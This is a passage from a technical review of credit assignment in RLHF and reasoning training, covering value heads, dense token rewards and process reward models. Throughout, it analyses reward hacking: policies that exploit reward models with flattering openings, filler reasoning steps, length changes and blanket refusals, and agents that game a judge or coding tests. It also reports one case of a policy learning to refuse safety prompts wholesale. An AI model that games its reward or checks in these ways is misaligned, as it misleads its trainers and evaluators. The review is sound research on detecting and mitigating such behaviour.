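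Most steps barely changed the chance of success. In a solution about the vertex of a parabola, two of the eight steps completed the square, which raised the chance by 0.2 and 0.5. The other six had no effect. In another solution, a single mistaken step lowered the chance by 0.6. In mathematics, then, the true credit often belongs to a few steps, even though the score covers the complete response. Some jumps in the estimate mark neither an insight nor a mistake. In an exercise on adding fractions, one routine step lowered the estimate by 0.3 and the next raised it by 0.4. The policy may have been more likely to make a mistake at that point, but chance could also produce such a pair, since with nine continuations per estimate, the difference between two estimates near 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.24.

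The VinePPO algorithm drops the value head. It samples nine continuations from the start of each reasoning step, and the change in their average reward from one step to the next becomes the advantage of every token in the step. This made each training iteration up to five times slower for the small model and twice as slow for the large one, but training needed far fewer iterations. In wall-clock time, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy 3.0 times faster with the small model and 1.51 times faster with the large one. It also ended with higher test accuracy on both datasets.

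Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gain to better value estimates because they kept all other settings the same. But the two methods also differed in how far back they spread credit. The PPO runs used $\lambda=1$, the best setting in their search, while VinePPO credits each step only with its own change in value, as $\lambda=0$ would. At $\lambda=1$, updates are correct on average even with a poor value head, so much of the speedup probably came from removing noise.

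### Tracking changes within a response

Later studies repeated the test on newer models. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, trained a value head for a frozen Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and checked it on about 5,000 partial solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems. On problems it hadn't trained on, the head had an average error of 0.161. Predicting the policy's average score on the problem at every position, as GRPO in effect does, gave an average error of 0.164. The head's predictions clustered around that average, much like those of the stuck head in the five-token example. Each reference value came from only 20 continuations, so part of both errors is sampling noise, but that noise can't explain why the head's predictions stayed so close to the average.

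*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests only whether the value head predicts the direction of changes in the sampled success rate. In one example, a trigonometry solution falsely claims that $x=0$ is the only solution. The sampled success rate fell by 0.992 across that claim, while the head's prediction rose by 0.036. Over many responses, the head got the direction right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. Many true changes are so small that their measured direction is mostly noise, but in a separate test with a frozen policy, counting only changes larger than their sampling error raised accuracy only from 50.5% to 51.2%.

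These errors matter even at $\lambda=1$, where the difference between two neighboring tokens' advantages equals the change in predicted value between them. If the value head predicts the direction of that change no better than chance, PPO ranks the parts of a response in close to random order.

*TPPO* repairs the value head by having it output the change in the log-odds of success at each token and summing these changes. The repair improved direction accuracy only to 53.9%, but raised average mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two Qwen3 models. Either small improvements in tracking raise scores a lot, or the repair also helps in some other way.

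In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used 256 continuations to check a value head on Qwen3 models. The head's mean squared error reached about 0.15 near the end of a response, which corresponds to a typical miss of 0.39. In the two kinds of reasoning step that made up 90% of all steps, its predicted changes in value had almost no correlation with the sampled changes. They think the head lacks information, since it has to judge an attempt at a problem it may be unable to solve. They therefore showed it two other labelled attempts at the same problem, usually one correct and one incorrect. The error near the end fell to about 0.05, but the correlation for changes rose only to about 0.2.

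A value head's predictions may also change too late. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that predicted values didn't fall at an error that later led to a contradiction. They rose when a response verified a conclusion, but not at the earlier steps that had produced it. The paper attributes this to the head predicting final success rather than the correctness of the current step. This can only be part of the reason, because an accurate prediction of final success would also fall at an error, unless the policy usually recovers. The evidence is thin, consisting of preliminary experiments illustrated by two responses.

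Making a value head larger may not be the most effective way to improve its accuracy. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trained ordinary value heads and *generative critics*, which write text to produce their estimates, to fit the same fixed set of values. The generative critics improved more as model size increased.

Value heads are more accurate at the start of a response. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained models to decide when to use a tool. Without a warm-up, the head predicted about 0.5 for every question, and its predictions differed from actual success rates by 0.238 on average. With a warm-up on selected data, the average difference fell to 0.043 for a 7-billion-parameter model. But judging how hard a question is doesn't help divide credit among the tokens of the answer.

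### Long responses and heads copied from reward models

Some of the worst failures came from how developers initialized the value head. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied standard PPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that reasons at length before answering. Its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, dropped as soon as training began, and its responses became much shorter. The answer checker did not reward responses for being short, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

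Yuan and colleagues followed a common practice in RLHF and started the value head as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score only finished responses, and it tends to give lower scores to incomplete text. When it is used as a value head, its predictions therefore start too low and rise as the text grows. Tokens then seem to raise the expected reward even when they don't change it, and the researchers found that this undeserved advantage was largest for early tokens.

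Errors in the value head can shorten responses. Suppose the policy succeeds half the time if it reasons for 1,000 tokens, but only 20% of the time if it answers at once. The head predicts 0.1 at the start and rises evenly to 0.5 over the long solution. Answering at once then gets an average advantage of 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1. With $\lambda=0.95$, the first token of the long solution gets only about +0.008, because almost none of the final score reaches it. PPO therefore reinforces answering at once more strongly, even though it succeeds less often.

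The fading signal also harms the value head's training, because PPO usually computes the head's targets with the same $\lambda$ as the advantages. In a long response at $\lambda=0.95$, the targets for early tokens depend almost entirely on the head's own predictions at later tokens, so its errors can persist.

Yuan and colleagues made two repairs. *Value pretraining* trains the head on responses from a frozen policy before PPO begins. *Decoupled GAE* uses $\lambda=1$ for the head's targets and a lower value for the policy's advantages. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both and added a $\lambda$ that depends on the response length $l$, with $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$. This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. *VAPO* also includes several changes unrelated to the value head. The AIME scores, in percent, were:

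| Training method | Yuan and colleagues | *VAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without value pretraining | – | 11 |
| Full method without decoupled GAE | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method without length-dependent λ | – | 45 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Group-based method (GRPO or its variant DAPO) | 35.8 | 50 |

The first column is for a context limit of about 8,000 tokens. The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, compares this PPO run with a run of the repaired method that used twice that limit.

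The best $\lambda$ for the policy also differed from the one in VinePPO. Yuan and colleagues scored 41.9 with $\lambda=0.99$ and 29.4 with $\lambda=1$. Their responses could be several times as long as VinePPO's, which makes the advantages at $\lambda=1$ noisier. Relying partly on the value head's predictions can therefore help when responses are long, provided the head doesn't start out badly biased.

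These scores show that a badly initialized head can ruin training, but they don't measure how well the repaired heads track changes within a response. The heads that Liang and colleagues tested tracked such changes poorly even after 50 steps of value pretraining. In the same study, *VAPO* scored slightly below DAPO on average with both 4B and 8B models, so its lead over group-based methods may not be general.

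### What head errors could mean for exploits

None of these studies examined where PPO assigns credit for an exploit. Almost all used mathematics problems and an automatic answer checker, which is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

The errors found in value heads would misplace the credit for an exploit in different ways. A head that predicts the group average would, like the stuck head, spread the credit for a flattering opening over the whole answer. If a head's predictions move up and down at random, a low $\lambda$ would concentrate the credit on arbitrary tokens. A head that reacts late would move the credit to the text after the compliment.

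Value heads may also be better at predicting exploits than at predicting mathematical success. Judging a half-finished proof requires working out part of the mathematics, whereas predicting an extra point for a compliment only requires recognizing the compliment, which a head copied from the reward model may do from the start. Researchers could test this by scoring the continuations with a reward model instead of an answer checker, then comparing the rise in the head's prediction at "thoughtful" with the rise in the sampled average.

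### Errors in the sampled estimates

Such a test would depend on the quality of the sampled averages, which carry no information if every continuation gets the same score. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a graph with ten branches. The model never succeeded, so VinePPO calculated an advantage of zero for every step and the model learned nothing, even with more continuations per step. On a smaller graph, which the model could solve about 20% of the time before training, VinePPO needed fewer iterations than a variant of GRPO.

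Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, questions whether feeding a partial response back into the model restores its earlier state. While a model writes, the software stores intermediate results for each token. Re-feeding the text computes those results again, usually in differently sized batches, which changes the order in which numbers are added. Computers round as they add, so the token probabilities come out slightly different.

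Matteson measured the effect on GSM8K solutions, at tokens where the model's two most likely choices had similar probabilities. The credit for each token was the success rate of continuations after it minus the success rate after the runner-up, with four continuations of each in the main experiment. Matteson estimated every credit three times with the same random seeds, twice from the stored results and once by feeding the text to the model again.

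Excluding tokens where all the estimates were zero, the two estimates from stored results disagreed about whether the credit was positive, negative or zero in 15% of cases, and the re-fed estimate disagreed with the first one in 34%. Across six configurations and three models, re-feeding added between 14 and 28 percentage points to the disagreement. Most of the disagreement was between zero and a small positive or negative credit, and the credit switched between positive and negative in at most 6.2% of cases. The average shift was −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

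This noise mostly averages out, but it affects which individual tokens are selected. Matteson selected all tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction. In the main experiment, the overlap between the stored and re-fed selections (tokens in both, divided by tokens in either) was 0.68, compared with 0.84 for the two selections from stored results. Software that fixes the order of the additions removed every disagreement in a test on 395 tokens. The study covers one dataset and only tokens at which the model was undecided. Matteson also develops a tool for saving model states but prefers the fixed-order software, which other people wrote.

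This problem probably has little effect on the VinePPO results. A tiny change in probabilities can alter one sampled token, and the rest of the continuation then diverges. Re-feeding therefore acts much like drawing new random numbers, which VinePPO does anyway, and averaging over 256 continuations removes most of that noise. The risk is greater for a researcher who uses four or eight continuations to identify the one token responsible for an exploit. Repeating the measurement under identical conditions would show how much of the apparent pattern is noise.

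## Training comparisons of sparse and dense token rewards

Value heads track changes within a response poorly, so several research groups have tried to distinguish the contributions of individual tokens by dividing the final score among them before PPO computes advantages. Most of their experiments use dialogue and summarization, where a learned reward model provides the score.

The early alternative was to collect more detailed human labels. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used human labels on short stretches of text, trained separate reward models for different goals, and gave PPO a weighted sum of their scores. Such labels add information that a preference between two whole answers doesn't contain, such as that "What a thoughtful question!" is irrelevant. However, *RED* objects that this labeling takes a lot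 of work, and *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* adds that annotators often disagree at this level of detail. Later methods therefore mostly try to derive token rewards from ordinary preference data.

### Ways of dividing a score

Chan and colleagues' method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), divides the score among the response's tokens according to the reward model's attention weights. It averages the last layer's weights over the attention heads and rescales them to sum to one over the response's tokens. A token with weight $\alpha_t$ receives $\alpha_t\, r(x,y)$.

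RED divides the score by how much it changes as each token is added. It applies the reward model's output layer at every position and takes differences:

$$\tilde r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

These rewards sum to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone, and the prompt's score is the same for every response to it.

Suppose the policy answers the egg question with "Thoughtful question! Six minutes." The reward model gives this answer 2 points, and would give "Six minutes." only 1. Suppose also that its attention weights are 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30, and that its score starts at 0 for the prompt and moves through 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 0.7, 1.6 and 2.0. The token rewards are:

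| Rule | Thoughtful | question | ! | Six | minutes | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Attention (ABC) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Change in score (RED) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Removing the compliment would lower the score by 1 point. ABC gives its three tokens 0.4 and RED gives them 1.1, so RED comes closer to locating the exploit here. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the final score, and a bad sentence in a good answer still gets a positive reward. RED can give negative rewards, but they aren't always justified. "Six" loses 0.4 only because this reward model gives lower scores to text that breaks off after a number. PPO also credits "Six" with the rewards that follow it, which reduces the error. Whichever rule applies, the flattering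 answer gets 2 points in total and the plain one gets 1.

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) introduces Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which rewards each token with a multiple of DPO's implicit reward, the log ratio of the token's probability under a DPO-trained model to its probability under the reference model. An ordinary reward model still scores the finished response, partly to keep responses from becoming extremely long or short. RTO therefore adds a second evaluator, the DPO model, instead of only dividing the reward model's score among tokens. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) builds on these token rewards and gives extra weight to difficult stretches within a response.

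*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses SHAP and LIME, two methods for explaining a network's output. Both score many copies of a response with different tokens hidden, then fit a linear formula in which each token's coefficient estimates how much its presence adds to the score. A softmax turns the coefficients into positive shares that sum to one, so even a token that lowers the score gets a small share of a positive reward.

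The researchers then tune how much weight to give SHAP, LIME, attention and the undivided score. In each of 25 trials, they train the policy briefly with one set of weights and measure its average reward on held-out prompts. They use a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next set. The reward model is therefore used both to train the policy and to decide how best to divide its score.

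### Faster and steadier learning

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with the usual sparse reward and with a uniform rule that gives each token an equal share. They used PPO on three tasks and reported the average reward during training:

| Task and policy | Sparse | Uniform | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-J (6B) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
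| Helpful dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7B) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, ABC reached the sparse reward's best score in fewer than half as many steps. On summarization, the difference is within the margin of error. On dialogue, splitting the reward equally across tokens achieved most of ABC's gain, although an equal split contains no information about which tokens matter.

Dividing the reward equally among the tokens probably helps because it puts some reward close to every token. With $\lambda$ below 1, a reward given only at the last token fades before it reaches the opening words. When Chan and colleagues forced GPT-2 to write 140 to 160 tokens, training with the sparse reward became unstable and often lost a good policy it had already found. Training with dense rewards, including equal shares, stayed stable. However, they did not search extensively for settings that would have helped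 the sparse reward.

A noise test in *RED* also suggests that the reward needn't be divided accurately among tokens. *RED* added random noise to each token's reward, as large as the normal variation among the token rewards in that response, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. Training with these noisy rewards still beat training with the sparse reward.

In the cleanest test of reward timing, Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and kept each response's total reward fixed while varying how they spread it across tokens. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers and corrects for its preference for longer ones, the win rate was 27.0% with rewards at every token, 23.8% with rewards at the end of each sentence, and 21.1% with the whole reward at the last token.

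Another variant subtracted the summed DPO rewards at the last token, so the total reward was just the ordinary reward model's score. This is potential-based shaping, so it doesn't change the best policy. The win rate was 27.5%, which suggests that the DPO model helped by giving feedback earlier rather than by changing which responses scored best.

In the paper's main comparison, RTO scored 27.0% and ordinary PPO 19.5%. This result is harder to interpret because PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while RTO combined a 1-billion-parameter one with the DPO model. RTO also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data.

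Zhong and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the speed. Suppose a response is a series of $H$ choices among $A$ tokens, and its score is the logarithm of its probability under an ideal model. With only total scores, finding the best response can require trying all $A^H$ responses. With a separate score for each token, a search can abandon an opening as soon as its probability falls too low. If the ideal model gives the best response a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, then $A^{\xi+1}$ tries are enough, provided this is less than $A^H$. For 20 choices between two tokens and a best response with a probability of at least 1 in 8, the number of tries falls from about a million to 16.

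This result assumes the token scores are correct. If they contain an error, the same kind of search can find the response that exploits it just as quickly.

### Higher rewards without better answers

Faster learning produces higher reward, which can come from better answers or from better exploitation of the reward model. Chan and colleagues found that ABC earned more reward than sparse training at almost every level of KL divergence, but those scores came from the reward model used in training. AlpacaEval 2 provides some independent support, since its language-model judge preferred ABC's dialogue answers to those from sparse training 69% of the time. Chan and colleagues still warn that a method designed to improve optimization could worsen overfitting to the reward model. Their experiments did not show more over-optimization than ordinary RLHF, but they say they did not explore the question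 fully.

*RED* makes the difference between reward and quality easier to see. Its researchers trained three 7- to 8-billion-parameter models on Nectar, a dataset of ranked answers to questions. They reported reward scores, apparently from the same reward model that guided training, and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the model before PPO. The last two columns below give GPT-4's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses:

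| Base model | Reward, sparse PPO | Reward, RED | GPT-4 margin, sparse PPO | GPT-4 margin, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 1.46 | 3.48 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| LLaMA3 | 3.97 | 5.63 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.16 | 4.50 | +6.5 | +5.0 |

For LLaMA, the oldest model, the reward and GPT-4's margin both improved greatly. For LLaMA3, the reward rose by 1.66 points while GPT-4's margin hardly changed. GPT-4's percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 comparisons per model, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but LLaMA's gain is much too large for that. ABC did worse than sparse PPO on this dataset for both LLaMA and LLaMA3, which *RED* attributes to attention weights being a poor guide to what the reward model scores highly.

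Another test of RED used separate models for helpfulness and harm. With RLOO and LLaMA, the helpfulness score rose from 1.33 to 2.27, but the harm score rose from 0.85 to 2.05 and the share of safe answers fell from 44% to 37%. Training rewarded helpfulness minus harm, and that difference also fell, so this isn't a clear case of reward hacking, but the helpfulness score alone would have been misleading.

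Koo and colleagues conclude, more favorably, that explanation-based rewards avoid overfitting. Their results on a helpfulness dataset fit this. For a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, using SHAP to divide the score among tokens gave almost the same average test reward as the sparse reward (5.91 compared with 5.94) but a higher AlpacaEval win rate against the starting model (54.0% compared with 48.7%).

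Their results on UltraFeedback, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, fit it less well. All nine dense variants earned a higher average test reward than the sparse one, but four had a lower win rate. SHAP raised the reward from 4.35 to 4.46 but lowered the win rate from 57.6% to 53.8%. The best variant, a tuned mixture of SHAP and LIME, raised the reward to 4.51 and the win rate to 64.8%. Some of these differences may be noise, since the gains in reward are small and the researchers tested many variants. But choosing a variant by its reward would not reliably have picked the one with better answers.

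### Do a few influential tokens dominate training?

*S2T-RLHF* (July 2026) directly connects credit assignment with reward hacking. It argues that when every token is trained on a single score, "a small subset of tokens or patterns" with an outsized effect on the reward model can dominate training. It proposes dividing credit among sentences first, then among tokens, because people judge answers by their sentences and single-token estimates are noisy.

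The method makes up to three versions of each sentence, each with one word deleted, and scores the response again with each version. It uses the changes in the score and in the sentence's numerical representation to estimate an influence vector, which shows how strongly and in what direction the score responds to changes in meaning. A formula from bargaining theory turns these vectors into shares of the score. If the vectors of two sentences are at right angles, their shares are proportional to the vectors' lengths, so a compliment with a vector three times as long as the advice's would get 75% of the score.

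A small network, trained along with the policy, then assigns weights to the tokens within each sentence. Multiplying a token's weight by its sentence's share gives $w_t$, and PPO uses the advantage

$$A_t = A_{\text{seq}}\left[(1-\mu) + \mu\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right]$$

$A_{\text{seq}}$ is the advantage of the whole response, $\bar w$ is the average weight, $\mu$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and clipping limits extreme values.

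The paper's derivation shows only that most tokens' advantages have the same sign. This means credit is spread widely over the response, which is nearly the opposite of a few tokens dominating training. The paper argues from the shared signs that a few tokens do dominate, but the derivation doesn't establish this and the paper doesn't measure it.

Training on a single score per response concentrates the updates on the influential tokens when averaged over many responses, but accurate token-level credit would do the same. The concentration therefore occurs because the evaluator gives higher scores to responses containing those tokens, not because training uses a single score.

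The remedy also doesn't remove the shared signs. The weights $w_t$ are never negative, so the factor in brackets is never negative either, and every token is still pushed in the direction of $A_{\text{seq}}$. In "Thoughtful question! Six minutes.", both sentences have three tokens. Suppose the compliment's share is 75%, the weights within each sentence are equal, $\mu=1$ and clipping has no effect. Each token of the compliment then gets 1.5 times the response's advantage, and each token of the advice gets half of it. The method would therefore reinforce the compliment more strongly than uniform credit does.

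The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. They judged the answers with GPT-4o-mini and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. This is better than reusing the training score, although two reward models from the same family may share errors. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, S2T-RLHF won about 53% of comparisons with standard PPO and lost 36.5%. With the larger reward model, it won 51.1% and lost 39.5%. Tests with Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B gave wider margins. The advantage over ABC was less consistent, because ABC did better under the larger reward model on two of five datasets, both concerned with toxic language.

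Finer credit also moved the policy further from the reference model, though this doesn't by itself mean more reward hacking. Averaged over three runs, KL divergence late in training was 0.0052 for standard PPO, 0.0062 for sentence-level credit, 0.0084 for the full method and 0.0090 for token-level credit alone. In the one run the paper plots, the full method drifted furthest.

At a high learning rate, ABC and SCAR, which estimates each token's marginal contribution to the score, became unstable. In one illustrative run, their KL divergence kept rising while their training reward fell below zero. S2T-RLHF avoided this collapse, but each training step took 82% longer than with standard PPO. The run is evidence that noisy token-level credit can destabilize training, but not evidence about reward hacking, which would have raised the training reward.

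Researchers could test the claim more directly by adding a known bonus for one word to the reward model's score and measuring how often each method's policy uses that word at the same KL divergence.

### Errors that survive redistribution

The main objection to treating any of these methods as a defense against hacking follows from addition. Write the reward model's score as

$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \varepsilon(x,y)$$

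where $u$ is the response's true quality and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that optimization can concentrate on responses where $\varepsilon$ is large and positive, even if the score is accurate on average. If the token rewards add up to $r$, they include the same error, so the compliment keeps its undeserved point, as it does under potential-based shaping. *S2T-RLHF* concedes this in its discussion of limitations, saying that redistribution can't correct a reward model's systematic biases.

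Token rewards that change a response's total reward can make reward exploitation worse. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. This applies to standard RTO, whose total includes the DPO model's errors as well as the reward model's, but much less to RED, which changes the total by the same amount for every response to a given prompt.

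An experiment by Zhou, Ji and colleagues, in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (2025), separates the choice of evaluator from the way its score reaches the tokens. They trained a model to rewrite rejected responses into preferred ones and to leave preferred ones unchanged. Comparing a response with this model's output gives the token rewards. Tokens earn +1 until the first disagreement. After that, a token that disagrees earns −1 and one that agrees earns 0. The researchers gave PPO either these token rewards or their sum at the end of the response. The results for Gemma-2B were:

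| Measure | Before PPO | Ordinary reward model | New evaluator, sum at the end | New evaluator, token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average summary length | 147 | 162 | 145 | 149 |
| Helpfulness score on safety prompts | −3.5 | −9.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| Safety win rate against the starting model | 50% | 59% | 71% | 88% |

Training with the ordinary reward model made summaries longer, probably because the longer summary was the preferred one in 61% of the model's training pairs. Changing the evaluator removed this diffuse exploit whether or not the rewards were dense.

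With the ordinary reward model, the policy learned to refuse requests on safety prompts, which made its answers much less helpful. Using the new evaluator barely helped when its score was given only at the end of the response, but giving the score token by token prevented most of the loss. With Llama2-7B, the end-of-response score prevented part of the loss, and token rewards prevented most of the rest.

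Since the rewards from both versions of the new evaluator add up to the same total, the difference must come from the path that training took. Token rewards may keep a policy from settling early on a poor solution, such as refusing everything, even though they don't change which solution scores best. These particular token rewards also favor text that the evaluator would write, which is close to imitation, so other kinds of token reward may not have this benefit.

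Most of these studies infer over-optimization from length, refusals or disagreement between judges. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) measured reward hacking directly in coding tasks. It compared a dense reward, which gave partial credit for each test a program passed, with a sparse reward, which gave credit only if the program passed every test. Both rewards apply to the whole response, so the comparison tests the effect of partial credit, not the effect of dividing the reward among tokens.

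Hacking took over slightly later with partial credit, but the difference was not statistically significant. The first hack appeared no later with partial credit than without it. The first 50 hacks received a smaller advantage, probably because ordinary attempts also earned partial credit, so the hacks beat the average by less. By the end of training, the amount of hacking was nearly the same with both rewards.

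## Training runs that exploited step-by-step scores

Most of the methods in the training comparisons only divide a response's score among its tokens. A process reward model (PRM) adds a new score for each reasoning step, and these scores need not add up to the reward for the whole response. In several training runs, the policy raised its total score by writing more or fewer steps, without solving more problems.

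### How a process reward model learns to score steps

A PRM is usually a language model with an extra output that estimates, at the end of each step, whether the reasoning is correct so far. Every step in its training data needs a label, which comes from people or from sampled completions.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. Labelers marked a step as neutral if it was reasonable, correct and easy to check, as positive if it also made progress, and as negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step. The researchers used the process reward model only to choose among finished solutions, scoring each by the product of its step scores. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,860 attempts per problem solved 78.2% of the test problems.

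This recipe has weaknesses that matter once a policy trains on the scores. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive, so a correct step that achieves nothing can get full marks. This made little difference when choosing among finished solutions, where counting neutral steps as negative solved 77.4% of problems. Labeling also stopped at the first mistake, so the PRM had no examples of how to score later steps. Even before anyone trained a policy on these labels, many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps during an early phase when labelers extended solutions one step at a time.

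Because human labels are expensive, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labelers with a second model that completes the solution eight times from the end of each step. A *hard* label marks the step as good if any completion reaches the right answer, while a *soft* label records the fraction that do. The soft label estimates the same quantity as the sampled averages in VinePPO. The hard label, which *Math-Shepherd* used for training, is more lenient. If each completion has a 20% chance of success, the step has an 83% chance of being marked as good.

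Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that such labels depend on the completions that follow a step, not on whether the step itself is correct. Filler can also get good labels, because an empty step in a solution that is on track doesn't stop the second model from reaching the right answer.

During reinforcement learning, each step's score goes on the last token of the step. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write this as

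$$r(s_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} R_k & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token of step } k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$. As with other dense rewards, an early step also gets credit for the scores of later steps.

Adding up step scores can work. *Math-Shepherd* trained Mistral-7B with PPO on such rewards and raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when a reward model scored only the finished solution. The paper's 512-token limit may have helped by leaving little room for extra steps.

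### Filler steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues tested whether a PRM could improve training that already had an answer checker (*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, 2024). They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and the PRM added up to 1 point for each step. They built the PRM from the same model and trained it on hard labels.

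With the answer checker alone, accuracy on MATH rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the PRM's scores added, it fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, while responses grew much longer and contained many more steps.

One of these responses was supposed to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It opens with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which contain no mathematics but score between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps consist of a single word or an emoji. Its rewards total 146.42. A correct answer adds 5 and each step adds at most 1, so the response must have had more than 140 steps.

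Errors by the PRM explain only part of that total. The PRM scored the opening steps far too high, but it gave a step consisting of the word "nothing" 0.13, which is a reasonable score for an empty step. When training adds up the step scores, a step like this still increases the total.

Gao and colleagues confirmed this by editing correct solutions by hand. They made three versions of one solution to a problem about sharing baseball cards. In the first they added steps such as "Step done" at the end, in the second they copied a middle step several times, and in the third they repeated the final sentence. The added and copied steps raised the summed score far above the original's. These edits involved no training, so the increase comes entirely from the PRM and the way its scores are combined.

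They also tested two common remedies for long responses on the edited solutions, subtracting a penalty for each step and dividing the scores by the number of steps. With the penalty, the versions with added or copied steps still scored higher than the original. Solutions that repeated the final sentence enough times scored higher than the original under both remedies.

### Limiting what extra steps can add

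Gao and colleagues propose two other remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

*Delta* subtracts the next step's score. For a solution with $K$ steps, it uses

$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

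The last step gets no PRM reward because the answer checker already covers it.

Suppose the steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, and the policy then adds ten filler steps that score 0.95 each. These are the totals under several rules, excluding the reward for a correct answer. The first column shows the total if the policy stops after one step.

| Rule | First step only | All three steps | Three steps and ten filler steps |
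|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.9 | 1.4 | 10.9 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Product | 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.032 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Clip, threshold 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Delta | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Filler multiplies the sum almost eightfold. It also raises the average, because good scores for trivial steps dilute the bad scores for real ones. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) observed this in training in *ScalePRM*. They used a *generative* PRM, which writes out a check of each step before judging it, and based 40% of the reward on the fraction of steps the PRM marked correct. The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, began to break simple arithmetic into tiny steps. One problem took it 19 steps early in training and 39 steps later.

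Clip gives no reward for filler that scores above the threshold and subtracts points for filler below it. At a threshold of 0.5, each of the single-word steps that scored between 0.12 and 0.20 would have reduced the total reward by at least 0.3. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that run computer commands. One of its rewards depends on a language-model judge that checks for repeated attempts to fix a problem, and an agent could mislead the judge by rerunning the same test command. The paper therefore adds automatic checks for repeated or pointless commands. A step that fails a check gets −1 and any other step gets 0, so the agent can't accumulate points from this reward.

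Delta works because the scores in between cancel:

$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_1$$

In the example with filler, the rewards are 0.7, −0.1 and −0.65 for the original steps, then eight zeros, 0.95 and a final zero. They add up to 0.9, the score of the first step.

But each step is trained on the sum of rewards from that step onward, not on the total. Gao and colleagues prove that the sum from step $k$ is $r_k$, the step's own PRM score, plus the reward for a correct answer. Earlier steps no longer get credit for leading to filler, but a filler step still gets its own score of 0.95. If the policy could either finish or add another filler step, with the same chance of a correct answer, the update would favor the filler by 0.95.

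The updates don't match the total reward because of the order of subtraction. A filler step raises its own reward and lowers the previous step's by the same amount, but the algorithm credits each step only with rewards from that step onward. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by subtracting the old value from the new one. The Delta runs still stayed stable, perhaps because the reward for a correct answer was five times the highest possible reward for a step.

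Gao and colleagues report these accuracies on MATH. *Greedy* means that the policy always takes its most probable token:

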